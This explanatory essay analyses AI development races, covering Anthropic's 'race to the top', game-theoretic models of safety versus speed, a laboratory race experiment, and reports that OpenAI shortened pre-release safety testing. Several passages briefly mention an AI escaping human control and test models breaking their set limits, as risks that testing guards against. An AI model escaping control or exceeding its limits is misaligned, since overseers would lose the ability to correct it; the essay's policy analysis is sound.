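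A leading company may also have more influence on the law. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require something developers already do. A company with competitive models can show that a practice is feasible in a way that a university or campaign group can't.

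Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's policy also lowered the company's own *c*. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes they would not have managed it without a public target. He is less sure that it was worth the effort.

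### The race to the top

The test so far leaves out any effect on rivals that stay ahead, which is the main concern of Amodei's "race to the top". In the November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how this works in recruitment, writing that many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Amodei writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

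Customers and the press can apply similar pressure. Fortune reports that Anthropic's emphasis on trust and caution has helped it win business from large companies. Amodei compares these pressures to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate them, and he thinks people underestimate them for the same reason.

The effect is easy to add to the test. If the careful company's example lowers its rivals' risk by *u*, entry helps when

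*s*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*u* > *d*.

In the original example, lowering the rivals' risk by one point adds 0.75 points to the gain, bringing it to 3.25 points. The loss is three points, so entry is now slightly worthwhile. Even a company with no chance of leading would do good if *u* were larger than *d*.

Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the field, so it matters how close to the front Anthropic needs to be. He writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic may once have aimed for that position. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front for its research, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. This is hearsay, and it no longer describes Anthropic, since Amodei now writes about giving up parts of the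 company's commercial lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this encourages others to race on both. Mowshowitz considers this a poor deal because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If that is right, *u* would be small even if rivals copied all of Anthropic's practices, because those practices would not prevent a superintelligence from escaping control. Amodei's strategy depends on good practice being enough to make the risk very small, which Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts without arguing for it.

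### What rivals copied

The safety framework is the best-documented example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model would need before reaching each level of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that another 11 companies had one by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since brought in rules that draw on these frameworks. Like Anthropic, some companies have also built classifiers (automatic filters) that block help with biological weapons.

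Other practices and hopes got less far:

- **Risk Reports.** Anthropic introduced these in February 2026 to assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and to explain why it went ahead. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way.
- **Agreement about danger.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous level would persuade other companies and governments to act with it. It concedes that this mostly didn't happen, partly because its own tests couldn't show whether a model had reached the level.
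- **Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic committed to these on its own in September 2026. Amodei also asked governments to require them of other companies, which suggests limited confidence that rivals would simply copy the idea.

Even the frameworks spread slowly. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. The essay calls this the "adoption problem", meaning that competition can make developers safer without making all of them safe enough. In the test, the risk comes from whichever company leads, which could be the last to adopt good practices.

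It is also hard to say how much of the copying Anthropic caused. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could have led several companies to similar frameworks. This seems likely for Meta, which published its framework in February 2025, the deadline that it and 15 other companies had accepted at a government summit in Seoul the previous May. In a talk transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had often led and others had followed, but "not always", and that it sometimes copied them too.

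The practices that spread most widely were fairly cheap. A company can publish a framework or filter questions about pathogens without giving up its place in the market. Protecting a model from theft by a hostile state is far more expensive. Anthropic previously presented that protection as something it would do itself, and now lists it as a recommendation for the whole industry. So the race to the top probably works best for cheap precautions, while the test is whether a leader would take the expensive ones.

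### Spending a lead

A developer that is well ahead has time for slow precautions. Suppose it needs four months of extra alignment work before it can safely release a model. With a six-month lead, it can do the work and still release first, but with a two-month lead, it must either cut the work short or let its rival pass. Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States relies on the same idea, applied to countries instead of companies.

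Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead many times since, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

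Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back its model was real restraint, but it did not slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that November. If the false rumour that Mallaby describes did hurry that release, Anthropic was adding to *d* despite its restraint, merely by being a credible competitor.

Anthropic is now more reluctant to give up a lead for safety. Williams and Freund explain that under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it will add stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky doesn't believe that such a policy will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

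This makes the promise to spend a lead hard to rely on. A company that spends a short lead will lose it. A long lead would be safer to spend, but the company would have to move very fast to build one, and its rivals would probably speed up in response. The leader would also need to know when to stop, and Anthropic's experience with biological risk suggests that this could be difficult. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

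### What the careful company gives its rivals

A newcomer also brings ideas and trained people into the field, and its rivals can use both. In 2019, while at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how AI improves predictably as developers make models larger and train them on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. So people who worried about AI helped show the industry how to make it more capable.

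Anthropic has tried to limit this. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. But safety research can also speed up progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model better behaved and also easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers argue about whether this "really" was safety work, but it believes it was, because later safety methods built on it. If so, publishing one method can raise both *u* and *d*.

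Hiring can have a similar double effect. A careful company attracts people who care about safety, and some of them would otherwise have worked for its rivals. If they would have restrained those rivals, their absence raises *r*. But rivals may also improve because they are losing candidates, as in Amodei's recruitment story. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the rivals want those people back.

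### Who decides which company is careful?

The test also needs an honest estimate of *r* − *c*, which usually comes from the company making the argument. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) suggests that every company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of AI's power. If five developers each put their own risk at 20% and everyone else's at 30%, at least four of them are wrong. Yet all five would see the same case for entering, and each could add to the danger.

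Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge oneself too favourably, doesn't require anyone to lie. A company's founders choose safety measures they believe in, so they will rate those measures highly. They also see their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly from outside. Developers that overrate their own caution are also more likely to enter the race, so they make up a larger share of the companies in it than of those that considered entering.

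Karnofsky describes such pressure inside Anthropic unusually frankly. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain danger levels could have forced the company to pause, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. The new policy removes some of the pressure by making the consequences of such a finding less severe, partly by giving up the implied promise to pause.

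Money adds to the problem. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could discuss the weaker policy at length without mentioning that Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public. A financial interest is a good reason to want someone else to check a judgement, even though it doesn't show that the judgement is wrong.

A small error in estimating risk can remove most of the gain from entry. If the company in the original example believes its risk is 20% when it is really 27%, the gain is 0.75 points instead of 2.5, and nobody can measure such risks to within seven points.

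Outside review would help, but developers have allowed only some. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to leave out of its public reports. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company has since let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Critics are not persuaded, and more than 1,000 people signed a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

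### Is it really an arms race?

Everything so far has taken for granted that coming first is worth something. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, challenges this with three simple games. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs one unit. In the "arms race", a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, and both players lose ten units. In the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance of that destruction, and otherwise the arms-race rules apply. One player's expected payoffs are:

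| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

With these payoffs, the game is an arms race when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and your best move is to build regardless of what your rival does. Above 90% it is a suicide race, in which you should never build. Between those limits, such as at 50%, you do best by matching your rival, so two players who trust each other can both safely abstain.

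Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and one of them makes racing look better. The game treats a rival's victory as a loss of ten units, the same as extinction, which is close to the "better dead than red" view. If a rival's victory were a loss of only two units, building in response to a rival would stop being worthwhile once the chance of destruction passed 50%. The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, so it leaves out *d*.

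A more detailed model by Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one version, AI that doesn't share human goals has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety, and a player who puts all its effort into safety gives up a 50% chance of winning. Even with these assumptions, which seem to favor racing, the player's best choice is to put all its effort into safety. This is because half of the safety benefit passes to the rival, and a rival halfway to full safety is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

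That result depends on the rival using the research. If the rival ignores what others publish, the player has given up the race for little benefit. Still, in the model, a developer can sometimes do more good by making the likely winner safer than by trying to win.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that many people moving fast doesn't prove that moving fast is in their interest. This is a reply to the objection that companies are plainly racing, whatever the models imply. Cities could compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it held treasure or enemy soldiers. Individuals' incentives can also differ from everyone else's. In an article for Time, Grace observed that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal.

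Karnofsky agrees that the situation isn't a standard prisoner's dilemma but concludes that if some rivals will build whatever happens, a careful company gains nothing by waiting for them to stop. Even in Grace's 50% game, the best reply to a rival that is certain to build is to build too. But that is as much a reason to bind the rival by law as to race it. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic can't risk being careful alone, by its own logic it must push harder for regulation that covers everyone.

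## Does competition make developers take more risk?

The inequalities for racing and for entering a race both include a term for the danger that haste adds, but not the source of that danger. Economists and AI researchers have built models in which each competitor chooses how careful to be, so the danger follows from what the competitors want and know. Competition makes developers less careful in most of these models, but not all, and few of the models represent a short timeline.

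### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

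A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in Grace's arms-race game. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

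If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, an enmity of 0.5, and full knowledge of each other, the leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the weaker team no reason to overtake it. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the weaker team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* − 0.3 = 0.5*s*, so the leader chooses *s* = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%.

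In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Raising the enmity to 1 in the example cuts the leader's safety level to 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead also shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. The leader in this model would always win, but it still takes risks because its rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk under different assumptions about what teams know. The table applies them to capabilities from 0 to 2, which means differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

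| Competitors | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility and more information increase the risk in this model or leave it about the same. Adding teams usually does too, but it can occasionally lower the risk. If capability ranges up to 4, the enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capability hardly affects the result, every team drops all its precautions.

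The result about information is the least secure, because it assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck influence who wins. In their model, learning each other's capabilities makes teams compete less if they are far apart and cut more corners if they are close. The first effect is larger unless small leads are very likely to decide the race, so in those cases teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Emery and colleagues also find more danger when the losers' systems can cause harm, because teams that are behind cut more corners and every team is tempted to rely on others' safety work.

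### When the prize is close

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team chooses once, and the model doesn't include the length of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2019) does. Developers advance over many rounds, either safely or unsafely but faster. They receive small payoffs for intermediate advances and a large prize for reaching AI supremacy. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

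A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), gives an example of why the length of a race matters. The prize is 10,000 units, and intermediate advances bring a benefit of 4 units a round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, those smaller benefits total at most 400, so almost all of the possible gain comes from finishing first, and developers who ignore safety win. If it lasts a million rounds, they total as much as 4 million, and the prize hardly matters.

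Even in the short race, competition leads to too much risk-taking only for a middle range of risks. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, that range is a 33% to 78% risk of a setback. Within it, developers would do better as a group if they were all safe, but competition favours the unsafe ones. Self-interest is enough to make developers careful when the risk is higher. At lower risks, the extra speed is worth the danger in the model, so regulation would do more harm than good. In a long race, policies that encourage risk-taking are even needed under some conditions.

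This supports part of the case that short timelines create pressure to cut corners. But the model doesn't justify cutting them, because it implies that the pressure is a reason for regulation when the risk falls in that middle range.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, tries to estimate how much slower companies would go if they could agree on a pace. It models three equally capable companies during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

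Each company uses 5% of its computing power, or compute, to make its AI safer, chooses how much to use for making it more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company chooses. Cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 25% delays the end of takeoff only from 18 months to about 22, because research has diminishing returns and a slower company has more compute when it reaches each later stage.

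The monthly hazard, or rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already, is

λ = (*h* + *kv*)*e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having the current model in use, *v* is how fast capability is rising, *k* is the danger of each further unit of capability, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A company that slows down reaches each stage with more safety knowledge but spends more months there. The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

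A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the company that wins commercial leadership gets half of the industry's value, and all three share the other half equally. A company that finishes a year before two rivals that tie has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together. Each company therefore gets all the benefit of its own head start but counts only a third of the danger it creates.

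Gan measures the effect by calculating how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard to be worth accepting. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the required reduction is 0.25%, which is the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A racing company counts only a third of the hazard, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.75%. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing company therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3%, 33 times what the group would require.

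The outcomes are very different:

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company cuts its research to 0.06% | 35% at each of the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that allows up to 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The common rule that is best for the companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
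| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If the best common rule also raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

In the model, one company's restraint achieves only 27% of what the same restriction achieves when it binds all three companies. This fits the claim that slowing down alone does little. But one company's restraint still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which would be an enormous benefit if the numbers were right, so the model doesn't justify racing merely because others race. The model also assumes that all three companies are equally careful and have no foreign competitors, so it leaves out two things that matter to supporters of racing.

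Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to a speed limit. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because a company gains as much from hurrying as before. If the audits led every company to raise its safety share to 25%, the companies would use part of the safety gain to go faster, putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%.

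Complete openness would work better than audits. If every company immediately published each discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the best shared rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they do publish also helps foreign rivals.

### What Gan's numbers can support

The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies chose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The model calculates how a rule would change the outcome if the example were accurate. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

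The fit fails if the racing takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes 50% a stable choice. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so hurrying avoids more of it. If the contest stays at its original strength, companies race harder, and with a takeoff of 9 or 12 months they put the maximum 95% of their compute into capability research.

It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the shared hazard alone then push companies past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so Gan's figure should be higher, but they show the model may not fit what a typical researcher believes.

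The 69-month takeoff depends heavily on compute continuing to double. By the end, the companies would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so 0.06% of it would be more than their entire original supply. If they bought fewer chips because they were doing less research, the best rule would be quite different.

The model's most important assumption is that safety research works. If it produced no useful knowledge, delay would only mean more months with a dangerous system, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model also assumes a steady rate of learning at every level of capability. Someone who thinks alignment will progress mainly by studying more capable AI models, as Anthropic has argued for some safety problems, has reason to doubt that extra time at a lower level is worth as much as the model implies.

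### When self-interest slows companies down

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than AI's top speed. There is no danger while the leading AI stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a disaster can end both companies' profits.

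Here is an invented example of the simplest case, in which the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. Suppose full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 20% a year if it advances alone and 10% if its rival advances too, and the safe pace is half of full speed. Keeping to the safe pace then costs 5% of growth a year if both companies do it and 10% if only one does. This produces three outcomes:

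- Below a 5% annual risk of disaster, both companies race.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, and keeping to the safe pace is.

In the middle range, both companies prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless. The threat of a race can keep both at the safe pace, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too.

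The thresholds are based on profits, not human lives. The companies in the example would race even at an annual risk of 4%, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the losses to society.

Secrecy can make cooperation harder. When there is a delay between building a model and releasing it, a company can secretly build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, companies keep to the safe pace only if that delay is short enough. Information therefore makes this race safer, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it increases the danger. Knowing a rival's position can reveal that the race is close, but it also makes an agreement enforceable.

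In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

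That is a precise version of the claim that someone will build AGI anyway. It explains how executives could sincerely fear the technology and still invest billions in it, and why they might ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every company would relieve them all of the pressure.

The models differ on whether a careful company can influence the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize for leadership is large compared with what each company would keep anyway, but speed up if it is small. Gan's main example falls exactly on the boundary, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals, although a very large one does slow them. Anthropic's hope of leading by example therefore depends partly on how the market rewards a lead, as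 well as on how persuasive its example is.

### Which of these races has a deadline?

Only some of these models say anything about timelines:

| Model | What represents a short timeline | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, because teams choose only once | None |
| Han and colleagues | A race of 100 rounds instead of a million | The prize dominates and ignoring safety wins |
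| Gan | A shorter takeoff | Companies race harder if the contest is equally strong |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing, because the race has no finish date | None |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No fixed date, because arrival depends on spending | None |

Han and colleagues come closest to the argument that a near date makes speed more valuable. Gan's timeline, by contrast, starts only after AI has automated much of its own development. In Gan's model, developers would therefore race harder if AGI came late and takeoff was fast than if AGI came early and takeoff was slow.

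Fudenberg and Koh's model has no deadline. Companies in it are more willing to keep to the safe pace if they care more about distant profits or expect faster progress in safety research. At any date, AI capabilities could speed up while safety research doesn't, which would leave the safe pace further behind full speed and make racing more tempting.

### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

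Whoever took the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version would face a 30% risk.

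The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as expected. Players there chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so a large enough change in risk may have had some effect.

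The scoring may help explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move in a nine-round race would win the whole prize instead of half. The risk of a setback would be only 10%, even in the version with a 90% maximum risk.

The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants' choices from the second round onwards. The most consistent pattern was that players copied their opponents. An opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round raised the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.640, or by 0.607 when the analysis also controlled for the player's own first move (*p* = 0.001 and 0.002). Either increase would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

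The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risk is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.238, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.113), or by 0.296 with the first move included (*p* = 0.048). On the second estimate, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. But when players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

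Neither effect reached the usual 5% significance threshold in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered. The coefficient was 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) for the opponent's last move and −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) for race position. The data are therefore too weak to support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The experiment can't show whether competition itself increased risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and the same prize. People might have chosen Unsafe almost as often without a rival, since it paid more in every round. The researchers also didn't vary the expected length of the race, so they didn't test the effect of a short timeline. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and bystanders.

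Players' tendency to copy each other may still matter outside the laboratory. If developers also copy each other's shortcuts, a report that one is cutting corners could lead others to do the same, even if the report is false. The experiment gives a reason to investigate that possibility, but playing anonymous opponents for £2 prizes is very different from making decisions on a company board.

### When competition rewards caution

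All of these models assume that safety slows a company down or takes resources from something more profitable. But preventing many everyday failures may be profitable. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor, warn others and sue. A company that prevents such accidents can charge more and keep its customers. Competition then gives it a reason to spend more on safety, which may include better testing, monitoring and security.

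Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for small risks and accidents that harm a product's own users, market pressure gives companies a reason to be careful beyond the threat of being sued. Market pressure is much less effective for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. Those people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, and a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, at least 90% of the cost would fall on others.

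Competition can also weaken the incentive for safety research. A company has to fund the research before knowing whether it will work, and rivals can then use the results. A serious accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss. This resembles the shared hazard in Gan's model, in which each company ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

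Whether competition improves safety therefore depends on the kind of accident. Developers may compete hard to make assistants that give accurate answers and don't leak data, while spending too little on preventing loss of control. Some work, such as better protection against hackers, both reassures business customers and makes a dangerous model harder to steal. But customers who expect a model to behave well in their own office would have little reason to pay for a test of whether it might escape human control.

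Trout thinks insurers could supply some of the missing pressure to limit risk by inspecting developers, setting conditions for cover and charging riskier companies more. But insurers competing for business may set their prices too low or accept superficial checks. Trout therefore recommends that governments require cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The company stands to benefit from such a requirement, although it did not fund the research.

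## Have developers cut short safety tests to meet release dates?

Most formal models of an AI race assume that a developer in a hurry does less safety work. Testing before release is a good place to check that assumption, because outsiders can compare the length of the tests with the launch date. In 2024, 2025 and 2026, insiders accused OpenAI of rushing its tests. OpenAI agreed that the schedule was tight in the 2024 case. The later accusations rest mostly on anonymous sources, although OpenAI has since admitted serious gaps in how it monitored some tests. The insiders mostly blame launch dates and competitors rather than a belief that AGI is near.

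### What testing involves

Developers test a new model to learn what it can do and what safeguards it needs. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others check alignment, for example by giving the model a task with clear limits and seeing whether it stays within them. Developers also ask people to attack the model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming.

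Tests of a model's dangerous abilities can be dangerous themselves. In its technical report on a 2026 security incident, OpenAI says it switches off some safeguards for these tests so that the results show what a model can really do. It runs the tests in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that should keep the model away from the internet and the company's other systems. The safety of the test therefore depends on the sandbox and whoever is watching it.

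Computers can run thousands of test tasks at once and mark the answers, but finding rare behaviour takes many tasks. If a model breaks its limits once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A developer needs about 3,000 tasks to reduce that chance to 5%.

Other parts of the work are harder to speed up. Specialists have to judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would really help an attacker, and someone has to read what the model did and work out why. The developer can't finish testing until it has the final version of the model, and if it fixes a problem, it should test again. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group also needs time to review the results before advising the company's leaders.

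A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, since a developer with twice as many computers can run the same automated tasks in half the time. It matters more whether people had time to understand the results and whether a bad result could still have changed the launch.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

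OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. An anonymous representative of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it".

The representative also said the team had prepared by doing practice runs and arranging for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the team had agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

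The two sides agreed on how long the tests took but disagreed about whether that was long enough. A bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched, which counts in the company's favour. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and analysis is the part that extra computers can't speed up. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed because OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought and later models might be more dangerous.

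Other former employees described a longer-standing habit. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said safety reviews rarely slowed anything down even before ChatGPT. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, he described a board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models for major risks before release. One of his examples was a new version of the Bing search engine, which Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022.

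### From months to days in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a newswire summary, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but days for the new o3 model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless" and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

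The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate how suddenly things changed. If the Washington Post was right about GPT-4o, OpenAI had already completed a major set of tests in a week by May 2024. The two periods may also cover different work, since the week for GPT-4o covers only the tests under the Preparedness Framework. And a developer testing its fifth or sixth similar model can reuse methods it had to invent for the first. But greater efficiency does not explain the complaint about fewer resources as easily.

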